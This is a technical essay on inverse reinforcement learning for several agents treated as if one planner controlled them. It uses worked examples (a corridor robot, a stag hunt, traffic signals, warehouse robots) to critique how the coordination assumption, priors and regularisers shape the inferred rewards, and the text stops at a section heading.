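# Inferring rewards from several agents as if one planner controlled them

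## What it takes to infer rewards from several agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what reward an agent pursues from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward, a number for each situation the agent can get into, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), intending them for teaching machines by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system optimises.

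Their methods deal with one agent, but much of the behaviour that people want to explain comes from several agents at once, such as cars at a junction or robots in a warehouse. One way to extend IRL to these cases is to treat the agents' actions as if a single planner had chosen them all to maximise one reward for the whole team. This requires assumptions about how the agents coordinate, which the recorded behaviour alone cannot confirm.

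### What one agent's behaviour reveals

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The observer in IRL typically knows every part of the decision process except the reward, and has recordings of the agent's behavior.

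The observer must also assume something about the agent, usually that it acts optimally or nearly so. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes only that the expert tries to maximise a reward, without necessarily succeeding. Its motivating example is highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of such features, and the observer has to find the weights.

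A smaller case shows the difficulty. A robot works in a corridor with three bays: left, middle and right. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring bay, and its reward depends only on the bay it occupies. The observer watches it start in the middle, move right and stay there. If the robot is optimal, exactly two facts follow:

$$r_{\text{right}} \ge r_{\text{middle}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{right}} \ge r_{\text{left}}.$$

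Had either of the other bays paid more, the robot would have done better to settle there. Everything else about the reward stays open. Writing rewards in the order left, middle, right, all of these fit:

- $(0, 0, 1)$, the reading most people would reach for.
- $(0, 0, 10)$, the same reward on a different scale.
- $(0.95, 0, 1)$, where the left bay is nearly as good as the right one.
- $(0, 0, 0)$, where the robot cares about nothing, so that moving right is as good as anything else.

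Every policy is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere, so the zero reward fits any behaviour. This is a well-known case of a general problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy, in which many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that rescaling a reward never changes the optimal policy, and neither does shaping, which adds a bonus for moving between states that cancels out over the long run. Ambiguity is a problem when two rewards predict the same behavior in the situations the observer saw but different behavior elsewhere. If the robot starts in the left bay with a discount factor of 0.9, it crosses the corridor under $(0, 0, 1)$ but stays put under $(0.95, 0, 1)$, because staying gives a return of 9.5 and making the trip gives 9.05. More recordings from the middle bay would not distinguish these two rewards.

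### Maximum margin and maximum entropy

To get a single answer, the analyst must add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Two such rules matter for the multi-agent methods.

Maximum margin picks the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell applied the idea to the full set of rewards that make a policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies, using the discounted amount of each feature that a policy collects, which they write $\mu$. Their program looks for feature weights $w$ and a margin $t$:

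$$\max_{w,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_E \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu^{(j)} + t \ \text{ for all } j, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1,$$

where $\mu_E$ belongs to the expert and each $\mu^{(j)}$ to a rival policy that the algorithm has already found. The bound on $w$ is there because doubling every weight would otherwise double the margin.

In the corridor the features are the bays, and $\mu$ is the discounted time in each. The observed route gives $(0, 1, 9)$. Two alternatives are staying in the middle, which gives $(0, 10, 0)$, and settling on the left, which gives $(9, 1, 0)$. The observed route's margins over them are $9(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{middle}})$ and $9(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{left}})$. The rule picks the weights that make the smaller margin as large as possible, which are about $(-0.41, -0.41, 0.82)$. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero, and the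 reward that makes the left bay nearly as good as the right. The left bay comes out as bad as the middle one because of the rule, since nothing in the recordings showed that it was.

Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but they acknowledge that it may not recover that reward. This may be enough for someone who wants a car that drives well, but it is much less useful for learning what the driver values.

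Maximum margin also struggles when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because then there may be no reward under which the behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the rest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the optimal agent with a noisy one. When the agent's moves have certain outcomes, their model gives a path $\zeta$ with total features $f_\zeta$ the probability

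$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth two units more about 7.4 times. The name comes from the derivation: of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it favours no path beyond what the match requires. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The zero reward now makes every path equally likely, which is a poor account of a robot that turns right every time. Scale also acquires a meaning, since larger rewards describe a more reliable agent.

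The formula needs a correction when the environment is random. Entropy over whole paths includes the environment's randomness, which biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The causal version that Gleave and Toyer derive counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given the information available when it makes them.

Ziebart and colleagues tried their method on GPS traces of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, a modest improvement on the 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest road.

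They also fitted one reward to all 25 drivers, but this is still a single-agent problem. The model treats each trip as if the driver were alone on the road network, so no cab ever gets in another's way. The drivers share preferences about roads but have no common stake in one another's trips.

### What changes with several agents

Once agents do get in one another's way, the standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out much as follows. There are $n$ agents. At each step all of them act, their actions together form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$, and the joint action determines both the chances of the next state and what each agent receives:

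$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \quad\text{and}\quad R^i(s, \mathbf{a}) \ \text{ for each agent } i.$$

So one agent's reward can depend on what the others do. A joint policy assigns each agent its own rule of behaviour:

$$\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n), \qquad \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

A team reward is a single reward that all the agents maximise, often a weighted sum of their individual ones:

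$$R^{\text{team}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i c_i\, R^i(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Write $V^{i}_{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ under joint policy $\pi$, and $V^{\text{team}}_{\pi}(s)$ for the team's. A joint policy $\pi_*$ is team-optimal if no other joint policy does better for the team:

$$V^{\text{team}}_{\pi_*}(s) \ge V^{\text{team}}_{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and } s.$$

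It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain, by its own reward, through changing only its own policy:

$$V^{i}_{\pi_*}(s) \ge V^{i}_{(\pi^i,\, \pi_*^{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every } i,\ \pi^i \text{ and } s,$$

where $\pi_*^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. Team optimality allows the whole group to change course together and keeps score with one reward. Nash equilibrium allows one change at a time, and each agent keeps its own score.

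An outcome can be both a Nash equilibrium and team-optimal. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) gives the payoffs as 2 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the other gets 1. When both hunt stag, neither gains by switching, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and their total payoff is as high as it can be, so it is also team-optimal.

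Suppose an observer sees both hunters hunt stag but does not know the payoffs. If the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, it follows only that neither hunter would have gained by switching to hare. The other payoffs could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example that meets this condition, in which each hunter gets −10 if both hunt hare. In that game, hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium but splitting up is, so the inferred game can differ a good deal from the one the hunters were playing. If the observer instead assumes a single planner, the sum of the two payoffs must be at least as high for stag–stag as for each of the other three outcomes, but the observer learns nothing about how the hunters divide that sum. Some payoffs satisfy the single-planner conditions but violate the Nash ones, and vice versa.

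The observer therefore has to decide how the agents' choices fit together before drawing any conclusion about rewards. Lin and colleagues hold that the observer must know this in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. A short argument supports them. For any joint policy that prescribes a definite joint action in each state, we can define a reward that gives every agent 1 when the group takes that action and 0 otherwise. The policy is then both team-optimal and a Nash equilibrium. An observer who watches such a policy in a single game, with no restriction on the rewards, therefore cannot rule out either team-optimal play or a Nash equilibrium.

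An analyst who studies one agent at a time and treats the others as part of the environment is still making an assumption about how the agents' choices fit together, namely that the others do not respond to the agent being studied. Lin and colleagues discuss this for financial trading. In a market with very many traders, the effects of individual decisions tend to cancel out, so any one trader can reasonably treat the rest as random background. When a few traders dominate, each has to consider what the others will do, and the assumption fails.

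The single-planner assumption is appealing partly because it restores the simplicity of the single-agent case. Freihaut and Ramponi stress that different Nash equilibria of the same game can have different values for the players, whereas all optimal policies of a single agent have the same value. All team-optimal joint policies also have the same value. The group can be treated as one agent whose action is the joint action, so maximum margin and maximum entropy methods carry over. Natarajan and colleagues used this approach in 2010 in the earliest extension of IRL to several agents, assuming a centralized controller that sees the whole state and sets every agent's action.

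### Three claims inside the single-planner assumption

"One planner controls them" is really several claims, and a group can satisfy some of them without the rest.

One requirement is that the agents share a reward, which is stronger than having similar rewards. Two commuters who each want a short trip have rewards of the same form, but with a shared reward, both would receive reward when either got home early.

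Another is that somebody, or some process, chose the joint policy as a whole. A shared reward does not guarantee this. Suppose the two hunters pool their catch, so that stag–stag is worth 4 to the team, hare–hare 2 and a split 1. If both are hunting hare, neither can improve the total alone, since switching to stag lowers it from 2 to 1, but switching together raises it to 4. Hare–hare is therefore person-by-person optimal, meaning no agent can improve the team's reward by changing only its own part, but a planner would have picked stag–stag.

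The strongest form of the assumption adds that the agents share all their information while they act. Amato (2026) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this normally requires fast, free and perfect communication, so that each agent's action can depend on what every agent has seen. It is easier if every agent can observe the full state, because a planner can then work out the joint policy beforehand and give each agent its part, and the agents don't need to communicate during the task. If agents see only part of the state, planning together beforehand does not give them the same information during the task. The model for that case is the Dec-POMDP, in which agents share one reward but each acts on its own partial observations.

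Robots run by one operator can satisfy all three claims. The operator sets the objective, and one program computes every robot's moves. A good network brings each robot's sensor readings to that program before it computes the moves. If the network becomes slow or unreliable, the robots still have a shared reward and a jointly chosen plan, but no longer have shared information.

A trained firefighting crew satisfies some of these conditions. Its members want the same outcome, and training settles much of who does what before they arrive. But inside the building, each member sees only one room and can relay only a fraction of what they see by radio. The policy they practiced also may not be optimal for the team, since a crew can settle into a worse equilibrium, like players who all hunt hare in a stag hunt. The same reservations apply to Lin and colleagues' example of a basketball team that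 plays for total points rather than any one player's statistics. Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly models a person and a robot working together with a common reward but separate local views.

None of the claims holds for drivers from different households. Each driver wants to reach a different place and gains nothing from a stranger's quick trip. Nobody chose their routes jointly, and each driver sees the road only from their own car. An analyst can still run single-planner inference on their traces, and it may well return a team reward, because for any fixed joint policy there is some team reward that fits it.

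## Setting up the inference when the planner sees everything

Two methods start from the simplest case, in which the planner is a centralized controller. In both, the team's behaviour constrains only the sum of the agents' rewards, so the analyst has to add assumptions to work out each agent's reward.

### Four traffic signals and a mediator

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) considers a small road network with a traffic signal at each of four intersections. Each signal can give the green light to one of four combinations of directions. Two of the signals are near a highway, so the traffic there matters more. A mediator controls all four signals and maximises a weighted sum of their individual rewards. The observer sees the signals change but not the mediator, and wants to recover the rewards.

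The method counts reward as an average per step, without discounting. Write $r^i$ for agent $i$'s reward in each state, $\rho^i$ for its long-run average, and $\bar r^i = r^i - \rho^i$ for the difference. With weights $c_i$, the mediator's version is

$$\bar r = \sum_i c_i\, \bar r^i .$$

Let $P_*$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the mediator takes the observed joint action in every state, and $P_{\mathbf a}$ the matrix when it takes some other joint action $\mathbf a$. The value of each state under the observed policy satisfies $v = \bar r + P_* v$, which gives $v = (I - P_*)^{-1}\bar r$. The reward depends only on the state, so one joint action can beat another only by leading to better states. The observed one is optimal if $P_* v \ge P_{\mathbf a} v$, or

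$$(P_* - P_{\mathbf a})\,(I - P_*)^{-1} \sum_i c_i\, \bar r^i \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every joint action } \mathbf a .$$

This is Ng and Russell's single-agent condition with the reward replaced by a weighted sum. Each row of $P_*$ sums to one, so $I - P_*$ has no inverse, and Natarajan and colleagues use $I - (1-\epsilon)P_*$ with a small $\epsilon$ instead.

The zero reward satisfies the inequality here too, so the method adds a maximum-margin rule:

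$$\max \;\; -\lambda \lVert \bar r \rVert + \sum_s \min_{\mathbf a}\, \big[(P_* - P_{\mathbf a})(I - P_*)^{-1}\bar r\,\big]_s ,$$

where $\mathbf a$ ranges over the joint actions that the mediator did not take. The bracket is the margin by which the observed joint action beats a rival in state $s$. The program adds up the margins over the closest rivals, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and keeps every entry of every $\bar r^i$ below a fixed ceiling.

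Apart from that ceiling, the program depends on the individual rewards only through their weighted sum. With equal weights, moving one unit of reward in some state from the first signal to the second changes neither the margins nor the penalty. The program can therefore recover at best the mediator's reward, not the individual rewards.

The weights have a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the observer knows them, and leave learning them together with the rewards to future work because the program would become non-convex. Even with a better solver, the observer could not separate an agent's weight from the scale of its reward, however much behaviour it saw, because doubling $c_i$ and halving $\bar r^i$ leaves every product $c_i \bar r^i$ the same. Natarajan and colleagues give each of the $M$ agents the weight $1/M$.

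### How the split removes the planner

Even with fixed weights, the joint program is too large to solve. Each signal distinguishes low, medium and high traffic for each of its four settings, which makes $3^4 = 81$ states. Four signals together have $81^4$, or about 43 million, and 256 joint actions. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split the program into $M$ separate ones. For signal $i$, with its own 81 states and four actions, the condition becomes

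$$(P^i_* - P^i_{a})\,(I - P^i_*)^{-1}\, \bar r^i \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ of signal } i .$$

This condition doesn't include the weight or any other agent's reward or action, so it is the condition for a single agent. The observer would infer the same four rewards if the signals were in four different cities, as long as each signal's record was the same. The setup uses the planner again only after the inference, when a learning algorithm adds up the four rewards and trains a controller on the total.

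The split loses nothing if no signal affects another's traffic and each reward depends only on the signal's own intersection. The team's value is then a sum of four independent terms, which the mediator maximises by maximising each one separately. The mediator is unnecessary in this case because the signals don't need to be coordinated.

On real roads, the cars that one signal releases arrive at the next. Suppose an upstream signal could clear its queue and gain 3, but the cars would block the junction downstream, which would lose 5. A mediator with equal weights holds the cars back, because releasing them would lower the total by 2. The true rewards satisfy the joint condition but violate the separate condition for the upstream signal, which requires that holding the queue is at least as good as clearing it by that signal's own reward. The separate program can therefore only return a reward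 that doesn't penalize the upstream signal for its queue, or that rewards it for having one.

Natarajan and colleagues warn against learning each agent's reward independently, because what is optimal for one agent may be bad for another, yet their split does exactly this. Lin and colleagues say the method leaves out interactions among the agents. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) likewise points out that the agents ignore their teammates during reward learning and treat them as part of the environment.

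The split also affects how much each signal counts. The penalties that Natarajan and colleagues try include the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the rewards, and the L∞ norm, which takes the largest of them. With either one, doubling a reward doubles both the margins and the penalty. The best reward is then either zero or as large as the ceiling allows, so every signal with a non-zero reward gets the same peak, whether or not it is near the highway. The highway was the reason for having weights, but the inferred rewards don't measure its importance relative to the other intersections.

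### What the traffic experiment tested

Natarajan and colleagues describe their problem in two ways. In the abstract, the observer watches the agents' "uncoordinated behavior", and a controller learns to coordinate them afterwards. In the main text, a centralized mediator already controls the agents while the observer watches. Separate programs are a reasonable approximation if each agent pursues its own reward, but if a mediator controls them all, the condition has to apply to the sum of their rewards.

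The experiment matches the abstract. Each signal's expert was a hand-coded list of rules. A typical list gives green to the first setting if its traffic is high, otherwise to the fourth if its traffic is high, otherwise to the first if its traffic is medium, and so on. The two signals near the highway give top priority to the north–south direction. Each list uses only the traffic at its own intersection, and none maximises a team reward.

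The researchers used these rules to generate about 15,000 state–action pairs per signal, then inferred the rewards and compared the resulting policy with the experts'. With more training examples, the learner agreed with the experts in more states, but beyond 8,000 examples it began to diverge from them. Natarajan and colleagues attribute the divergence to the learner improving on the experts. In a run with 16,000 examples, the number of vehicles at the intersections stayed nearly constant under the learner but rose drastically under the experts. The researchers conclude that the learner had found the correct reward function.

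That conclusion does not follow from the result. The inequality assumes that the experts' behaviour is optimal for the inferred reward, and no policy can beat an optimal one on that reward. If the learner did better, either the experts were not optimal or the comparison used a different measure. Here the researchers chose the number of vehicles as the measure. The rule lists had no reward of their own to compare with the inferred one.

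The result makes sense if each rule list is optimal for its own signal alone and the learner does better because it optimises the total. But then nobody was optimising the total while the observer watched, so the data did not come from a single planner.

The improvement may also have little to do with the rewards. The learner chose its actions at random, favouring those with higher value. A two-page version of the work, by Natarajan and colleagues under the same title, lists both policies for five traffic states. In each state the experts always take the same action, while the learner's most likely action has a probability between 0.3 and 0.43. Choosing uniformly at random among the four actions would give each a probability of 0.25. Such a signal gives every direction a turn, which alone could clear the queues that a strict priority list leaves standing. Ruling this out would require comparing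 the learner with a signal that changes at random or on a fixed cycle, but the published comparison includes only the experts.

The two-page version also has a test in which a central controller did produce the behaviour. A hand-coded controller moved agents on a 5×5 grid towards the centre, and the inferred values peaked there and fell off with distance. This is a reassuring check on the algebra, but because all the agents were heading for the same cell, studying each one separately would probably have revealed the same peak.

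### Maximising the summed values

Lin and colleagues keep the planner in the inference. They study two-player games in which the players follow a "utilitarian cooperative strategy", choosing their joint action to maximise the sum of their values. Either player may give up some of its own reward if that increases the total. The rewards can depend on the joint action as well as the state.

To derive the condition, define what agent $i$ can expect if the team takes joint action $\mathbf a$ now and follows the observed policy $\pi$ from then on:

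$$Q^i_\pi(s,\mathbf a) = R^i(s,\mathbf a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf a)\, V^i_\pi(s').$$

The observed policy is a cooperative strategy if no joint action in any state would raise the total:

$$\sum_i Q^i_\pi(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_i Q^i_\pi(s,\mathbf a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } \mathbf a .$$

The condition covers only one change of joint action at a time. This is enough because, by a standard result for Markov decision processes, if no single-step change improves a policy, a longer series of changes won't either. Because the two agents can change their actions together, the condition also rules out the case in which both hunters keep choosing hare because neither would gain by switching alone.

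Everything in the inequality is linear in the rewards. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be long vectors with one entry for each combination of state and joint action. Let $D_\pi$ be the matrix that turns such a vector into the corresponding $Q$ values. Its entries depend only on the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, all of which the observer knows. Finally, let $B_\pi$ select the entries for the actions that the policy takes, and $B_{\mathbf a}$ those for joint action $\mathbf a$. The condition becomes

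$$(B_\pi - B_{\mathbf a})\, D_\pi\, (r_1 + r_2) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf a .$$

To choose among the rewards that fit, Lin and colleagues use Bayesian inference. The analyst first describes each agent's likely reward by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $K_i$, independently for the two agents. The observed policy then has probability one if it is a cooperative strategy for the rewards and zero otherwise, which presumes that the cooperative strategy is unique, as Lin and colleagues claim. The most probable rewards solve

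$$\min_{r_1,\,r_2}\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{2} (r_i - \mu_i)^{\top} K_i^{-1} (r_i - \mu_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (B_\pi - B_{\mathbf a})\, D_\pi\, (r_1 + r_2) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } \mathbf a .$$

In words, the program moves the rewards as little as possible from the prior guess until the observed behaviour becomes optimal for the team.

### How the prior decides who wants what

The constraint depends only on the sum $r_1 + r_2$, so if a pair $(r_1, r_2)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(r_1 + d,\; r_2 - d)$ for any vector $d$. For example, we can set the first agent's reward to zero everywhere and assign the whole sum to the second, and the fit is just as good.

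The solution of the program shows exactly where the division comes from. Collect all the inequalities into one matrix, so that they read $A(r_1 + r_2) \ge 0$. The standard conditions for an optimum then give

$$r_i = \mu_i + K_i A^{\top} y ,$$

where $y$ holds a non-negative number for each inequality. The vector $A^\top y$ is the same for both agents, since the inequalities involve only their sum. If the covariances are equal, both agents therefore receive the same correction, and

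$$r_1 - r_2 = \mu_1 - \mu_2 .$$

So the difference between the two inferred rewards is exactly the difference that the analyst assumed beforehand.

Take two robots that meet at a doorway. The analyst's prior guess is that going first is worth 3 to robot A and 1 to robot B, and that going second is worth nothing to either. On these numbers a planner would send A first, but the observer sees B go first. With equal covariances (a variance of 1 for every entry and no correlations), the program returns:

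| | B goes first | A goes first | Value of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Robot B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | |

A's estimated preference falls by 1 and B's rises by 1, which is just enough for B going first to be optimal. The observation would fit equally well if only A's preference were much weaker than expected, or only B's much stronger. If the analyst is less sure about A and gives its rewards three times the variance, the same observation lowers A's estimated preference by 1.5 and raises B's by 0.5.

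In the same formula, $y$ is zero if the prior means already satisfy the constraint, and the program then returns them unchanged. A prior mean of zero always satisfies the constraint, so an analyst who uses it as a neutral prior gets the zero reward back.

Making the planner noisy does not remove the ambiguity. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a noisy planner for cooperative games, with costs in place of rewards. It defines a global cost as the equally weighted sum of the players' costs, each of which is a weighted sum of features. If a path's probability depends only on this total, any two ways of dividing the same total among the players give each path the same probability. When two players' costs contain the same feature, such as the distance between their vehicles, only the sum of its two coefficients affects the probabilities.

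But when a feature belongs to one player alone, such as its own steering effort, no other player's coefficient can substitute for its coefficient. Economists have found something similar for households. In *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) ask when an observer can recover the members' preferences from a group's total consumption, assuming only that the group's decisions are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. In general the observer can't, but apart from exceptional cases, it is possible if for each member there is at least one good that this member does not consume.

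The corresponding move in IRL is to restrict what each reward can depend on. Suppose A's reward depends only on A's position and B's only on B's. If we knew the total for every pair of positions, we could recover A's reward up to a constant from how the total changes when A moves and B stays put. Freihaut and Ramponi also turn to rewards defined over individual actions instead of joint ones, in their case for equilibrium play, because the rewards are not generally identifiable without such an assumption. For a single planner, even with this restriction, the behaviour still gives only inequalities on the total, and an agent's weight still can't be separated from the scale of its reward.

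### The grid games

Lin and colleagues tested the cooperative method on two small grid games. Two players move at the same time, one step in any of four directions, and bounce back if they collide. A player who reaches its home receives a reward of 1, and the game ends. The players have separate homes in the first game but share one in the second, where two barriers block half of all attempts to cross them.

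The players in these tests actually maximised the sum of their values. The researchers computed such a policy with a learning algorithm and gave the observer all of it, along with the transition probabilities. They compared the cooperative method with single-agent IRL and with a method by Reddy and colleagues that assumes a Nash equilibrium. They rescaled each inferred reward to run from 0 to 1 before measuring its error. They also had an agent plan with each inferred reward and play alongside the original partner, then measured the mean squared difference between the total value and the best possible total.

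| Method | Reward error, game 1 | Reward error, game 2 | Squared loss of value, game 1 | Squared loss of value, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.000227 | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
| Single-agent IRL | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| Nash-based | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.197 | 0.202 |

The cooperative method's reward errors look remarkably small, given that the behaviour does not determine how the total reward is divided between the players. This must be largely due to the prior. Lin and colleagues built in the assumptions that each player's reward depends only on whether that player has reached home, and that the other player's position has little or no effect on it. Both are true of these games, and the second is close to the restriction that makes a total divisible. They do not report the error of the prior mean on its own, which one would need to see how much the behaviour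 added.

The comparison with the other methods is also less informative than it looks. The Nash-based method made a wrong assumption about how the players coordinated. As Lin and colleagues formulate it, it also penalizes non-zero rewards instead of using an informed prior like the cooperative method's. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the right coordination assumption from that of a good prior.

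A small reward error doesn't guarantee good play either. In the first game, the cooperative method's reward error is about 40 times smaller than that of single-agent IRL, but its squared loss of value is still about half as large. Lin and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the work that numerical distance from the true reward can be a misleading measure of quality.

They also varied the prior in a simplified soccer game. The players are opponents, so the coordination assumption is different, but the Bayesian program has the same form. With the weakest prior, a player planning with the inferred reward never beat one planning with the true reward, losing 32.44% of the games and drawing the rest. With the strongest prior, it won 25.26% and lost 24.80%. The covariance expresses which rewards should be equal, and knowing this helped more than knowing roughly where the rewards were. I expect the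 cooperative version to be at least as sensitive to the prior, since its constraints don't restrict how the total reward is split between the agents.

### Choosing weights, a prior and a regulariser

An analyst who runs a single-planner inference must first choose how to weight the agents' rewards. Equal weights are the usual default, and they are easiest to defend when the rewards share a unit. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), for example, the team reward is the sum of the local rewards at nine intersections. Adding them makes sense because the designers specified the rewards, rather than inferring them, and used the same formula for all nine. If the rewards for a highway signal and a side-street signal came from separate inferences, an analyst who weighted them equally would be making an unexamined assumption about how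 their scales compare.

Recent work on learned rewards still faces this problem. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own teacher, who compares pairs of recordings and picks the one in which that agent contributed more. They fit a separate reward to each teacher's choices, add the rewards with equal weight and train the team on the sum. Because each choice concerns only one agent, nobody has to divide a total reward among the agents afterwards, which is an advantage over inference from joint behaviour.

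The learned rewards may still be on different scales. Mu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, each learned reward matches the true one up to a change of scale and a constant. When they analyse the sum, they assume the same scale for every agent, which the earlier result does not guarantee. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to agent A and nothing to B, and another is worth nothing to A and 2 to B. The second has the higher total, but if A's learned reward is three times too large, the first will total 3 and the second 2. In the kind of model they use, a teacher who chooses more consistently produces a reward with larger differences, and consistency has no obvious connection with how much an agent should count.

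Their guarantee also assumes that a teacher prefers a change in an agent's behaviour exactly when it improves the team's true return. Even then, they prove only that no agent can improve the team's result alone. Two hunters who both hunt hare also meet this condition, though they would do better hunting stag together. In their experiments, simulated teachers followed hand-made rules, and the trained teams did about as well as teams trained on the true reward. As with the traffic signals, good performance on the task does not show that the relative scales were right.

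*Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) combines separately learned rewards in another way. Each participant first fits a maximum entropy reward to its own data, with a penalty on the reward's size. A single step then combines the rewards by a kind of averaging. The individual inferences don't involve a planner here either.

A simple way to check the prior's effect is to add some vector $d$ to one agent's prior mean, subtract it from the other's, and run the inference again. If the prior covariances are equal, the total won't change, and the individual rewards will shift by exactly $d$ in opposite directions. An analyst who sees this should report the total and treat the individual rewards as assumptions. The total is enough to predict what the same team will do under the same planner, but not what one agent would do alone or with a new partner.

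The regulariser, the term that penalises large or complicated rewards, can have just as much influence. Natarajan and colleagues found that the L1 penalty gave sparse rewards, non-zero in only some states. The L∞ penalty gave high rewards to the states that the signals visited often, with sharp differences between states. With the L2 penalty, which is based on squared rewards, most states had non-zero rewards and the differences were smaller. A sparse result may therefore be due to the penalty rather than to a signal's reward depending on only a few traffic conditions.

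A penalty on the individual rewards can appear to identify each agent's reward. If the inference has fixed the total $r = r_1 + r_2$ and the analyst picks the division with the smallest sum of squares, the result is always $r_1 = r_2 = r/2$. The two agents then appear to have identical rewards, whatever they did. With an L1 penalty instead, many divisions of the same total are tied, and which one the analyst gets may depend on the solver.

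## Setting up the inference when each agent sees only part of the situation

The members of many teams can't share everything they see while they act, so a centralized controller is the wrong model for these teams. The usual alternative is the Dec-POMDP.

### Two robots and one lift

In Amato's finite version, a Dec-POMDP consists of

$$\langle I,\; S,\; \{A^i\},\; T,\; R,\; \{\Omega^i\},\; O,\; H \rangle ,$$

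where $I$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states. Each agent $i$ has its own actions $A^i$ and its own possible observations $\Omega^i$. $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf a)$ gives the chances of the next state, $O(\mathbf o \mid \mathbf a, s')$ the chances of what the agents then observe, and $H$ the number of steps. The reward $R(s,\mathbf a)$ has no index for the agent, because the whole team receives it together.

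An agent chooses its action from its own history $h^i$ of past actions and observations, since a single observation may reveal too little about the state. The joint policy is therefore

$$\pi(\mathbf a \mid \mathbf h) = \prod_i \pi^i(a^i \mid h^i),$$

whereas in the Markov game every agent's rule could depend on the full state.

For example, two warehouse robots, A and B, work in separate aisles that lead to the same lift. In each round, a crate appears in each aisle with probability ½, independently of the other aisle, and each robot's camera shows only its own aisle. A robot with a crate can take it to the lift or hold it back. The team's reward is $r_A$ if only A arrives, $r_B$ if only B arrives, and $-c$ if both arrive and block the door.

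Suppose all three numbers are 1. If both robots always deliver, the team averages ¼ per round, because collisions cancel half of the gains. If A always delivers and B always holds back, the team averages ½, which is the best that two robots with separate cameras can do. A controller that saw both aisles would send B whenever A had nothing to carry, and would average ¾.

Now suppose an observer sees A deliver every crate and B hold back every crate. If the robots chose the best joint policy for their separate views, it follows that

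$$r_A \ge 0, \qquad r_A \ge r_B, \qquad r_A \ge r_B - c .$$

The true reward satisfies all three conditions. If the observer instead assumes a centralized controller, $r_B \le 0$ must also hold, because in some rounds only B has a crate and the controller still leaves the lift empty. The observer would conclude that B's crates are worthless, although they are worth the same as A's.

### The plan is still central

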